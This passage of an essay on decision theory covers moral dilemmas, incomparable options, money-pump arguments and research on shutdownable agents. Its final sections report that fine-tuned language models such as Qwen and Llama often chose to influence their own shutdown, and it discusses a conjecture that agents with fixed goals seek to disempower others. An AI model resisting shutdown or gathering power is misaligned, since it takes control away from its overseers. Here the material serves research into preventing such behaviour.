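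Any hard floor also lets a small difference decide whether an option is acceptable. B meets floors of 4 but not floors of 4.01. The effect is even more abrupt under Skalse and Abate's rule, which ranks policies by how many floors they meet. With floors of 3, B ranks above A because it meets two and A meets one. Raising the floors to 5 reverses the ranking, since A still meets one and B meets none.

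Some objectives change abruptly at a certain level. A bridge either bears the weight of a lorry or collapses, so a little extra strength just below the strength it needs is worth far more than the same amount well above it. A legal limit can also be useful because everyone knows where it is, even if a slightly different number would have worked as well. But a patient who waits 61 minutes is hardly worse off than one who waits 59, so a soft floor fits better than a hard one for objectives like this.

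## What each view says to do when every option is bad or none is best

The more minimum requirements a decision maker sets, the more often no option will meet them all. Suppose a dam above two valleys is about to burst. The operator can open the east channel, which will drown six people in the east valley, or the west channel, which will drown eight in the west valley. Opening both halfway will drown four people in each valley. If she does nothing, the dam will burst and drown twenty in each. She has a duty to protect the people in both valleys, and every option violates it.

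Opening the east channel would lead to the fewest deaths, so most people would probably tell her to do that. Philosophers disagree about whether she would still be doing something wrong.

### The obligation that remains

Bernard Williams, in 1965, and Ruth Barcan Marcus, in 1980, defended the idea that a person can be in the wrong whatever she does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, their best-known argument relies on "moral residue", the guilt or the duty to make amends that remains after someone has done the best she could. For Sartre's student, it runs as follows:

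1. If he leaves to fight, he will feel guilty for abandoning his mother, and it will be appropriate for him to feel this.
2. If he stays, he will feel guilty for not fighting, and this will be just as appropriate.
3. Guilt is appropriate only when a person has done something wrong.
4. So he does something wrong whichever he chooses.

Opponents reply that steps 1 and 2 assume what the argument should prove. Nobody doubts that the student should feel bad, but the feeling he should have might be regret, which doesn't imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain she causes, while rightly believing that she did nothing wrong. Regret can be as strong as guilt, so we can't tell from the strength of the student's feelings which of the two he ought to have.

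Step 3 is also doubtful. Suppose a boy on a sled slides under a car and dies. The driver was careful and could not have seen the boy, but he will probably still feel guilty, and we would find it strange if he calmly said he owed the parents no apology. Fives (2024) makes the related objection that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that a stronger reason defeated.

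These objections seem right, so feelings alone cannot establish that the operator did wrong. But both sides can agree that she still has duties after she opens the channel. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to whoever she let down, even though breaking the promise was right. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, recalls that Adam Smith called people like Oedipus "piacular", meaning that they have something to atone for but are not guilty. In the same way, the operator might owe the families an explanation and compensation without deserving blame.

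### The reply that the theory is mistaken

Many moral philosophers treat an apparent dilemma as a sign of a mistake in the theory that produces it. John Stuart Mill argued that if there were several ultimate principles, one might approve of an act that another condemned, and we would need a more general principle to decide between them. Henry Sidgwick thought that when two methods of ethics conflict, we have to modify or reject one of them. According to Sayre-McCord, John Rawls seems to have put his principles of justice in a strict order for a similar reason.

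They can support this reply with a short proof:

1. The operator ought to spare the east valley, and she ought to spare the west valley.
2. If a person ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.
3. If a person ought to do something, she can do it.
4. So the operator can spare both valleys, which is false.

Williams avoided the contradiction by rejecting step 2. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with his account of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to water the plants, it seems to follow that you ought to do both. Beirlaen therefore keeps the agglomeration principle but makes its use depend on the principle in step 3. Other defenders of dilemmas have rejected step 3 instead.

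The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another proof as stronger. The only way to spare the west valley completely is to flood the east one. If a duty carries over to whatever is needed to fulfil it, the operator's duty to spare the west valley gives her a duty to flood the east valley. But she also has a duty not to flood it, and the same act cannot be both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually deny that duties carry over in this way. Sayre-McCord finds the assumptions behind such proofs attractive but thinks the proofs are inconclusive, because defenders can reasonably reject at least one of the assumptions.

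Marcus argued that rules which sometimes conflict can still be consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. For example, a defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and must also be candid with the court. These duties conflict when her client commits perjury, but they would never conflict in a world without perjury. This definition doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied, but it does identify what would have to change for her to meet both duties.

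We could also remove conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules, as the philosopher Alan Donagan suggested. The operator's rule might be "never flood a valley unless that is the only way to prevent more deaths". The philosopher Lisa Tessman objects that some requirements are non-negotiable, because violating them causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and no benefit can make up for. If she is right, an exception would permit the operator's act but would not cancel the rights of the people in the valley.

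When no option meets every minimum requirement a designer has set for a machine, a requirement may be too strict, or the machine may be in a bad situation. If a hospital cannot meet its limits on both infections and waiting times, the manager should ask whether an extra ten minutes' wait is unacceptable. But at the dam, relaxing the requirement that nobody drowns would hide the problem.

### Why ask the tragic question?

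The tragic question is whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing. The answer won't change which channel the operator opens, but Nussbaum thinks we should still ask the question, because facing such conflicts helps us design a society in which fewer people have to make these choices. After the flood, for example, officials might build a spillway or install sirens.

Nussbaum's argument is compatible with using a single number to make the decision. In notes for a course at Pomona College, the lecturer points out that Nussbaum accepts cost-benefit analysis for deciding what to do, and concludes that her objection to it cannot be very damaging. Her objection does apply to an official who compares the totals, approves the flood with the lowest total cost and considers the matter settled.

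Societies also face tragic choices when they share out scarce medical equipment. According to Kirkus Reviews, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt consider markets, political bodies, lotteries and custom in *Tragic Choices* (1978), and find each untenable. With kidney machines, for example, a market would give the machines to rich patients, and a committee would have to announce whose life to save. A lottery might give a machine to someone who would barely benefit, while custom lets officials avoid an open decision without making the result fair. Calabresi and Bobbitt then consider mixed methods and conclude that cyclical patterns are the most common. This may be because every method sacrifices something people value, and the sacrifice becomes harder to ignore the longer a society uses the method.

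### Two cases under the four views

The dam is a tragic case. Suppose its operator once promised the east valley never to open the valley's channel. As an example of a hard case, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democratic country, where he is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose staying scores 9 for freedom and 3 for security, and emigrating scores 2 for freedom and 8 for security.

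| View | The dam | The emigrant |
|---|---|---|
| One number, with equal weights and no price on the promise | East channel | Stay |
| Unranked options, if the promise has no exact price | Either channel | Either country |
| Pareto frontier of deaths in each valley | Anything except doing nothing | Either country |
| A minimum on each objective | No option, if nobody may drown | Either country with floors of 2, neither with floors of 4 |

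The weighted sum gives the operator a definite answer in time to act on it. But if she counts the promise at all, she has to decide how many deaths breaking it is equivalent to. If it is as bad as one extra death, she should still open the east channel, because its total is 7 and the west channel's is 8. If it is as bad as three, the east channel's total rises to 9, and she should open the west channel.

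She also can't tell from the winning total that she has violated a requirement. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so there is no number below which an option becomes wrong. She would pick the east channel by the same calculation if the choice were between flooding six empty sheds and flooding eight. A defender can reply that the operator should publish the number of deaths in each valley along with the total. This would solve the problem, but it means keeping information that the total leaves out.

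An incomplete ordering doesn't show the violation either. Because of the promise, the operator may find the two channels incomparable, in which case she is permitted to open either. But she would also be permitted to choose either of two incomparable holidays, so calling a choice "permitted" doesn't show whether it is terrible or pleasant.

The frontier usefully eliminates doing nothing and leaves her with three options. In the table, only the floors identify the dam as tragic. For the emigrant, however, the result depends on where he sets the floors. His choice looks ordinary with floors of 2 and tragic with floors of 4, although the two countries are the same in both cases.

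### What to do next

Every view except the weighted sum may leave the decision maker with several options or none, so she needs another step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options on each value, then combine these evaluations as far as they can, which may leave some pairs unranked, and finally use a procedure to act on the result. Keeping the last stage separate lets someone adopt a rule for acting, such as tossing a coin, without pretending that the options are equally good.

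The rules that she could use at the dam do not agree:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Fewest deaths in total | East channel |
| Fewest valleys with any deaths | Either channel |
| Fewest deaths in the worse-hit valley | Both channels halfway |
| Keep the promise, then minimise deaths | West channel |
| Toss a coin between the channels | East or west, with equal chances |

**Least total violation.** Adding up the shortfalls is natural when they are all deaths. It is much harder when a hospital misses one floor by two infections and another by ten minutes, because the manager has to decide how many minutes are as bad as an infection. Floors were supposed to make that decision unnecessary, but their supporters may need such weights when no option is acceptable. Counting the violated floors avoids converting between units, but it treats a valley with one death the same as a valley with twenty.

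**A priority order** also needs no exchange rates but, as Ross pointed out, few moral rules always deserve to come first. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but an important promise can outweigh a slight harm. A priority order also doesn't help when a single rule creates the conflict, as the duty to protect one's children does for Sophie. Priorities are easier to defend when they follow lines of authority. For instance, Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a language model could always put its developer's instructions before its user's.

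**Randomising.** Tossing a coin gives the people in the east valley an even chance of escaping the flood, whereas the rule of fewest deaths gives them none. It also raises the expected number of deaths from six to seven. Wang notes that random choice is quick, takes few resources and may be fairer. But the agent's action then no longer depends on what it cares about, which partly releases it from responsibility. That may be why a coin toss seems acceptable for choosing a holiday but evasive for the student's decision.

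**Deferring to a person.** The emigrant's adviser, human or machine, should leave the decision to him because it is his life. At the dam, there may be no time to call anyone. Wang argues that self-driving cars could face so many hard choices that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. A supervisor may also find the choice as hard as the machine did. Deferring then adds her authority to decide and her accountability for the result.

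**Looking for a new option.** Suppose the operator could sound a siren and wait ten minutes before opening the east channel, so that only two people drown. If there is a 5% chance that the dam bursts first and kills forty, the expected number of deaths is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9, which is fewer than six. Waiting would reduce expected deaths as long as the chance of a burst is below about 10%. Someone who follows the general advice to search for a better option still has to decide when to stop searching.

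### When plausible principles form a circle

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that some decisions should have no single best answer because our principles conflict. His main examples come from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible conditions in this field cannot all be true together. We can illustrate one of his simpler theorems with four populations:

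- **P** has 100 very happy people, each with a welfare of 100.
- **Q** has the same people with a welfare of 101, plus a huge number of people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **R** has as many people as Q, each with a welfare of 2.
- **S** also has as many people as Q, each with a welfare of 3.

Four conditions then lead to a contradiction:

1. Q is at least as good as P, because everyone in P is better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
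2. R is at least as good as Q if the number of extra people is large enough, because it removes the inequality and makes nearly everyone better off.
3. S is better than R, because everyone is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, on the assumption that some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Conditions 1 to 3 imply, by transitivity, that S is better than P, which contradicts condition 4. So no complete and transitive ordering can satisfy all four.

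Eckersley argues that this already matters for machines today, because a program that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests makes trade-offs between how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem if the program has to produce a complete ordering, because people's answers to a series of comparisons can contain the same circle.

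He proposes giving machines partially ordered objectives, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Here, at least two of the comparisons in the circle must be left unranked. If we leave only P and S unranked, we still have S better than R, R at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as P, so S is better than P by transitivity. The same happens if we remove any other single comparison, because the rest of the circle still connects the two options.

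For example, we could leave P unranked against both Q and S, which would leave it unranked against R as well. This would suit someone who thinks that creating extra people with barely worthwhile lives makes a population neither better nor worse. Eckersley notes that one of John Broome's theories seems to leave enough room for this. On that theory, it is vague how good a life must be for adding it to be an improvement.

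Leaving options unranked doesn't fully satisfy the conditions. Condition 1 requires Q to be at least as good as P, and an ordering that leaves them unranked doesn't meet that requirement. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction" because the ordering doesn't rank P above Q, but a critic could call it a mild violation. A defender of complete orderings who accepts that S is better than P, as some philosophers do, has to reject only one condition, but has to reject it outright. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a controversial choice into a machine.

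He also considers a machine that assigns probabilities to complete orderings. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, for a circle of n conditions, at least one has a probability of violation of 1/n or higher.

Eckersley concedes that the hardest part of using partially ordered objectives is knowing how to act on them. He lists several strategies, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better action, and treating the unranked options as equal, but he thinks none of them is ideal. In the dam case, doing nothing kills forty people. Treating the options as equal is also flawed, because even a tiny improvement to one of them would then settle the choice. Probabilities give more guidance, since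 a machine could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin, and otherwise ask a person.

Eckersley thinks uncertainty might also make powerful machines safer. He conjectures, without proof, that an agent with a fixed, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while an agent with an uncertain objective will do so only if those others threaten a wide range of objectives. One reason for doubt is that money and power are useful for most objectives, so an agent unsure of its objective could still want more of both.

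### Machines that cannot tell a hard choice from a tie

Eckersley's gaps can mean either that the machine cannot determine which option is better or that the person it serves is torn between them. Wang thinks the distinction matters and argues that current AI agents cannot recognise the second case, a limitation he calls the Identification Problem.

A weighted sum gives each option a total, so any two options are either ranked or tied. The Pareto frontier can contain pairs that are ranked, tied or incomparable, but designers who then use weights to choose from it are comparing totals again. Wang also considers measuring how evenly an agent spreads its probabilities over the available actions. An agent that picks each of two actions half the time seems more torn than one that picks them 90% and 10% of the time, but it might choose evenly because it lacks information or because the actions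 are equally good.

He derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on people's intentions and values:

- **Blockage.** Suppose all the experts agree, without any doubt, that fairness and efficiency both matter and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct. Designers who have to supply one set of weights cannot give the machine this view.
- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found his choice easy, we would think that something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make serious decisions for us. Wang thinks that we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard.
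- **Unreliability.** As with other forced choices, a machine that learns from someone's holiday bookings cannot tell a preference from an arbitrary pick. Wang adds a third possibility, that she had no preference until she thought about it further.

The blockage problem seems the most serious, since it would remain even if people never disagreed or made mistakes. The untrustworthiness problem is weaker. Wang himself notes that we have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for us without requiring them to recognise hard ones. A machine could also display "this was a hard choice" and decide exactly as before, which might make people trust it more without giving them better reason to.

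Wang suggests using an ensemble, a group of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent has a preference only if all the models rank the options the same way. Suppose one model gives freedom a weight of 0.35 and another gives it 0.5. For the emigrant, the first model scores leaving at 5.9 and staying at 5.1, while the second scores leaving at 5 and staying at 6, so the agent reports a hard choice.

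Wang's ensemble applies the set of utility functions from the discussion of unranked options to an artificial agent, so it shows the same small-improvement pattern. Wang presents it as a concept and has not tested it. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide which weights to include. If the range is too wide, the agent will report hard choices where people see none, including cases where a person is exactly indifferent. If developers train the models on data, the models might also disagree because of training errors, and the output would look the same as for a hard choice. Wang insists that the ensemble represents several permissible weightings, not doubt about a single correct one, but developers would have to ensure this themselves.

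### Resolving a hard choice

Even an agent that recognises hard choices would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. He defines resolving a hard choice as going from no preference to a preference through deliberation. Picking an option at random doesn't count, because the agent still has no preference afterwards. Switching off all but one of the models in the ensemble doesn't count either. If Sartre's student thinks hard and decides to fight, he changes what matters most to him, and so becomes a somewhat different person.

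On this account, an agent can resolve a hard choice only by revising its own objectives. Wang says no known technology lets AI agents do this the way people do. Some programs can adjust their own rewards, but they follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

Wang doesn't recommend building agents that can resolve hard choices instead of just picking an option. Such agents might adopt goals that conflict with ours, and would be harder to understand. We may also want to reserve some value judgements for people. But if we ever want to hold an AI agent accountable for its hard choices, he thinks it would have to resolve them. He admits this is a big "if", since most philosophers seem sceptical that machines can be accountable.

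The student's case may also be a poor guide to what we need from machines. It matters that he resolves the choice himself because he has to live as the person he becomes. When a program allocates livers, the patients gain little from having the program resolve the choice itself. They need a rule that somebody can justify to them, and a person or committee can deliberate about that rule in advance.

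### What language models do

Language models complicate Wang's argument because they can discuss several objectives and describe a choice as hard. Wang doubts that this counts as making a choice. In his view, a model that recommends Lisbon is imitating a decision maker by predicting text, and has no interest of its own in seafood or low prices. That may be true, but if the model then books the flight, its output still determines where the traveller goes.

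Wang also argues that existing studies of models' decisions don't show that models can recognise incomparable options. Studies that borrow methods from economics assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they would miss any case where a model finds the options incomparable. Other studies look at what models choose when values conflict. Buyl and colleagues (2025), for instance, examine cases where the principles a model should follow conflict. But the principles "more apples" and "more oranges" can favour different bundles of fruit whether the shopper finds the bundles equal or incomparable, so conflict between principles isn't enough to identify a hard choice.

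He goes further and says that we cannot clearly separate incomparability from equality or uncertainty by observing choices alone. For equality, this seems too pessimistic. Researchers could give a model the small-improvement test, asking each question many times with the options in both orders, to see whether a slight improvement ends an even split. Uncertainty would be harder to rule out. The model might also just be imitating how people write about difficult decisions, without having any preferences that could be incomplete.

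### What would settle the dispute

No experiment can show whether the dam operator should feel guilt or only regret. Progress on that question depends on assessing the principles used in the proofs against dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of dilemmas need independent reasons to reject one of these principles. If their only reasons come from the disputed cases, the two sides reach a standoff.

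Nussbaum's practical claim is easier to test. Some hospitals could record every decision in which no option met their minimum requirements, while similar hospitals recorded only what they chose and what it cost. If she is right, the first group should face fewer such decisions than the second a few years later.

Wang's proposal depends partly on whether people can tell incomparable options from equal ones. He doubts that ordinary respondents could do this reliably, and worries that a few trained experts would not be representative. Researchers could ask people to label pairs of options as equal or incomparable, then slightly improve one option in each pair. If the two were equal, people should now prefer the improved one. Researchers could also check whether the choices an ensemble flags as hard are those that people find hard, and whether the people affected are more satisfied when the machine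 hands these choices over. If a weighted sum with a published list of violated requirements did just as well, designers would have little practical reason to build an ensemble, even if Wang is right about what makes the choices hard.

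## Whether an agent with unranked options can be exploited

If others could exploit an agent because it leaves some options unranked, designers would have a strong reason not to build such agents. The usual argument that they could relies on a money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that leaves it with less than it could have kept by not trading.

Suppose a traveller holds a ticket to Barcelona. She doesn't rank Barcelona against Lisbon, and a difference of €10 or €20 doesn't change that. A trader offers her a Lisbon ticket for her Barcelona one. She doesn't prefer Barcelona, so she may accept. He then offers the Barcelona ticket back in exchange for the Lisbon ticket and €10. She doesn't prefer Lisbon to Barcelona with €10 less, so she may accept that too. She now has the ticket she started with and €10 less.

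The same thing can happen to someone who chooses from the table of options and allows any weight from 0.45 to 0.55. She might swap A+ (10, 1) for C (0, 10), then C for A (10, 0). Both swaps are between unranked options, but she ends up with A, which is worse than A+ at every weight she allows.

If the traveller had found the two cities exactly equal, a €10 fee would have broken the tie and she would have refused the second trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that gaps matter in practice because of this insensitivity to small losses, without which they would work just like ties.

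This pump is unreliable because the traveller may refuse the second trade, in which case the trader has swapped one ticket for another and made no money. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing" and accepts that it is an implausible way to make money.

### A pump that forces every step

Gustafsson builds a stronger pump by first arguing that the traveller should not have made the first trade:

1. It is irrational to make both trades, since she pays for a ticket that she could have kept for free.
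2. If a series of choices is irrational and the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second choice is not. By then she can only have Lisbon or Barcelona minus €10, and she doesn't prefer Lisbon.
4. So the first choice is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does later, so it is irrational even if she would have refused the second trade.

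She should therefore follow a rule of precaution and not give up an option for a later choice that includes a worse version of it, unless the other option in that choice is better than the worse version.

The rule protects her from the first trader, but a second trader can use it against her. He tells her in advance that he will make up to four offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay €10 and keep the Barcelona ticket.
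2. Pay €20 and keep the Barcelona ticket.
3. Swap the Barcelona ticket for a Lisbon ticket, at no charge.
4. Swap the Barcelona ticket for a Lisbon ticket and pay €10.

If she refuses all four, she keeps her ticket and her money. But she reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, Barcelona and Lisbon minus €10 are unranked, so she might end up with either.
- At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave her with Lisbon minus €10, which is worse than the free Lisbon ticket. It could also leave her with Barcelona, but that is no better than Lisbon. The rule of precaution tells her to accept.
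- At offer 2, she is in effect choosing between Barcelona minus €20 and Lisbon. These are unranked, so she might end up with either.
- At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave her with Barcelona minus €20, which is worse than Barcelona minus €10. Her other possible result, Lisbon, is no better than Barcelona minus €10. The rule tells her to pay.

So she pays €10 to keep a ticket she already had. If the gaps in her preferences are wide enough, the trader can threaten to make a long series of such offers and charge her a large sum not to make them.

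The argument assumes that the traveller knows about all the offers and reasons backwards. It also assumes that if two options stay unranked when one is made slightly worse, they also stay unranked under some slight worsening of the other. Finally, it assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, and that preferences are irrational if they can force an otherwise rational person into a needless loss.

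Gustafsson also answers the objection that nobody could have a view on every pair of options. He suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This accounts for pairs that nobody has thought about, but it helps less with the lawyer and the clarinettist, where the person has made the comparison and still has no ranking.

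### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the first trader offers the Barcelona ticket back for €10, the traveller refuses, because she gave up the same ticket when she could have kept it for free. She goes to Lisbon instead. This doesn't go against any of her preferences, because she never preferred Barcelona minus €10 to Lisbon.

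The policy also changes how she reasons about the four offers. By the fourth, she has turned down a free Lisbon ticket, so she can't accept Lisbon minus €10 and will keep her Barcelona ticket. She can therefore accept or refuse the third offer without risk. At the second, she has already turned down Barcelona minus €10, so she can't accept Barcelona minus €20. Refusing the first offer now leads to Barcelona or Lisbon at no cost, so she no longer has a reason to pay as a precaution.

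Taken literally, though, the policy allows her to pay at the first offer, because she hasn't turned anything down yet. A rule about whole plans prevents this. Under this rule, she never follows a plan if another available plan would leave her with something better, and she chooses freely among the rest. Refusing every offer leaves her with Barcelona and all her money, so the rule excludes paying €10 to keep Barcelona. Sami Petersen formalized a rule of this kind in 2023.

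Thornley proves that his policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. It goes on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Suppose the policy then rules out Y for being worse than X, leaving Z. Z cannot be worse than Y, because by transitivity it would then also be worse than X, and the agent would not have gone on if both options were worse than X.

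The policy can fail when events surprise the agent. Suppose the traveller swaps her Barcelona ticket for one to Lisbon, the airline cancels the Lisbon flight, and she can now only buy a Barcelona ticket for €10 or stay at home. Both options are worse than the free Barcelona ticket she gave up, so the policy forbids both, and she needs an exception for such cases. Thornley adds that if an agent loses out because it didn't foresee what would happen, we can blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

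Gustafsson would object that the policy treats a sunk cost as a reason. Two travellers could have the same preferences and each hold a Lisbon ticket, though only the first used to hold a Barcelona ticket. A trader offers each of them a Barcelona ticket in exchange for the Lisbon ticket and €10. The policy requires the first to refuse and allows the second to accept, even though they face the same options and the first can no longer have Barcelona for free.

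One answer is that the traveller needs some way to pick between unranked options, and using her past choices to do so makes her no worse off by her own standards. If she may pick by tossing a coin, she should be allowed to pick this way too. This seems enough to settle whether a capable machine with incomplete preferences would lose money, since a designer can build the policy into it. It is less clear that this answers Gustafsson, who asks what rationality requires of the traveller at the moment of the second trade.

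The dispute matters in AI safety because many writers have claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow dominated strategies, which it could improve on in some respect without doing worse in any other. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, isn't about exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other expected-utility axioms also assume completeness.

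### Whether the gaps close anyway

A critic can reply that an agent following Thornley's policy ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Once the traveller has swapped Barcelona for Lisbon, she refuses Barcelona minus €10, as someone who preferred Lisbon would. No single series of offers can reveal that her preferences are incomplete, because for any undominated option she ends up with, some complete ranking puts that option first.

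Choices on separate occasions can reveal incomplete preferences. Suppose a traveller chooses Barcelona with a €10 fee over Lisbon in March, then Lisbon over Barcelona with no fee in June. If her tastes haven't changed, no complete and transitive ranking fits both choices, because it would have to rank Barcelona with the fee at least as high as Barcelona without it.

But if she knew in March about the choice in June, she made a mistake. She paid €10 to visit both cities, and she could have visited both for nothing by going to Lisbon in March and Barcelona in June. If she doesn't mind the order, the rule about whole plans excludes what she did. The more choices she plans together, the more often this happens. When the results of many small choices add up, the totals she can reach come close to forming a convex set, and the undominated plans are close to those that maximise some weighted sum.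 She can still use any weights in her range, but she has to apply roughly the same ones throughout. So the critic is right about long series of similar choices that an agent can plan together, such as a company's purchases, but not about a choice made once, such as a career.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would gain by agreeing to complete them. They model the agent as a committee of utility functions, each of which can veto a change. Suppose the agent expects one of two offers, with equal chances. The first adds 10 on objective 1 and subtracts 1 on objective 2, and the second does the reverse. Without an agreement, one member vetoes whichever offer comes, so the agent gains nothing. If the members agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain 4.5, which is half of 10 minus half of 1. Both would therefore agree, and the agent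 would then accept the same offers as an agent that weights the two objectives equally.

An agent that picks at random between unranked options accepts each offer half the time, so its expected gain is 2.25 on each objective. It does better than the committee with vetoes, but it would still gain by making the agreement.

The argument depends on which offers the agent expects. If every likely offer helps objective 1 and harms objective 2, no agreement benefits both members, so the gap stays. An agreement about one kind of trade also leaves other gaps open. The argument applies only if the agent cares about its average gain on each objective and can commit to future choices. Still, a designer who wants a gap to last should check whether the agent could benefit from closing it.

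### Take the sugar

Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) describes a puzzle about incomparable prizes that doesn't need a series of trades. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes will hold a ticket to Barcelona and which a ticket to Lisbon. A traveller doesn't see how the coin lands, but she does see someone add €10 to the left box. Which box should she take?

If she reasons from probabilities, she should take the left box. Each box gives her an even chance of either city, and the left one also gives her €10.

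If she reasons from what she would prefer in each state, the answer is less clear. If Barcelona is in the left box, she is choosing between Barcelona plus €10 and Lisbon, and she has no preference. If Lisbon is in the left box, she is choosing between Lisbon plus €10 and Barcelona, and again she has no preference. She knows that she would have no preference if she could see inside the boxes, so she seems to have no reason to prefer one now.

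Hare favours taking the money. Representing her preferences with several utility functions gives the same answer, because the left box has a higher expected utility under every function in the set. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield disagree, arguing that she may take either box because neither would be the wrong choice in any state.

Supporters of the first reply can say that the €10 gives her some reason to take the left box, while she has no reason to take the right one because she lacks a preference in each state. Opponents can answer that the €10 would be just as strong a reason if the boxes were open, yet it wouldn't settle her choice then, and ask why it should when she can't see inside them.

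Taking the left box doesn't conflict with negative dominance, because one of its possible prizes, Barcelona plus €10, is better than Barcelona, which is one of the right box's possible prizes. The puzzle is therefore a stronger objection to reasoning state by state than to incomplete preferences in general.

A second pair of boxes strengthens the case for taking the money. Suppose it also holds a Barcelona ticket and a Lisbon ticket, but in the opposite arrangement, again with €10 in the left box. However the coin landed, taking the left box both times gives her a trip to each city and €20, while taking the right box both times gives her the same trips and no money. Even reasoning state by state therefore rules out taking the right box twice. Someone could accept this and still deny that she has to take the money when there is only one pair, but if she met such boxes often and kept taking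 the right one, she would give up €10 each time.

### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Elliott Thornley and several co-authors want to use preference gaps to build machines that let people switch them off. Thornley showed in 2024 why ordinary preferences make this difficult. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone pressing it, or press it itself. He assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it interfered with the button. Any preference between running and being off then gives the agent a reason to prevent or cause a press, as in the earlier argument for putting shutdown instructions first. Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises Thornley's model in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

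Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start to its shutdown. For example, a coin-collecting agent would prefer six coins to five in a short trajectory, and nine to eight in a long one. It would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one.

Indifference would not work here, because one extra coin in a short run would break the tie and give the agent a reason to shut itself down early.

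Thornley and colleagues expect that such an agent would not spend resources to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose it could pay one coin to raise the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. If it pays, then whichever length it gets, it will have one coin fewer than it could have had at that length. If it compares its options length by length, it will decline. This is similar to the reasoning for taking the sugar, except that the agent also has to disregard the change in probabilities.

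### Experiments with shutdown

Designers cannot directly give a learning agent this gap, so Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried to produce it through training. Their reward function, DReST, gives less reward for a run if the agent has already often chosen that length in the same series of runs. If each repeat cut the reward by 10%, an agent that always chose long runs would get 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. An agent does better by mixing long and short runs while still collecting as many coins as it can in each.

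They tested DReST in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent can collect coins and can also press a button that delays its shutdown. They scored agents on two measures:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l ÷ most coins possible in runs of length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, and each sum is over all available lengths. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. If it chooses each length half the time, and collects all the coins in short runs and 80% of them in long runs, its usefulness is 0.9.

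The simple agents in these experiments learned to be both useful and neutral. In the journal version, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) call this "initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. That description is fair, because collecting coins on a small board is very different from the tasks people give to language models.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to larger neural networks and language models. In gridworlds set aside for testing, agents trained with DReST were 11% or 18% more useful than agents trained with a conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen and Llama, which came close to the maximum on both measures. They then gave the models a different kind of problem, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

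| Measure | Qwen before and after | Llama before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62, then 0.30 | 0.42, then 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice | 0.59, then 0.01 | 0.53, then 0.00 |

The first row matters more than the second if the model chooses at random in proportion to its probabilities, even though the second row looks like a complete success. A model with a 30% chance of interfering at each opportunity has about a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten independent opportunities. An agent that followed the theory would never give up anything to influence its shutdown.

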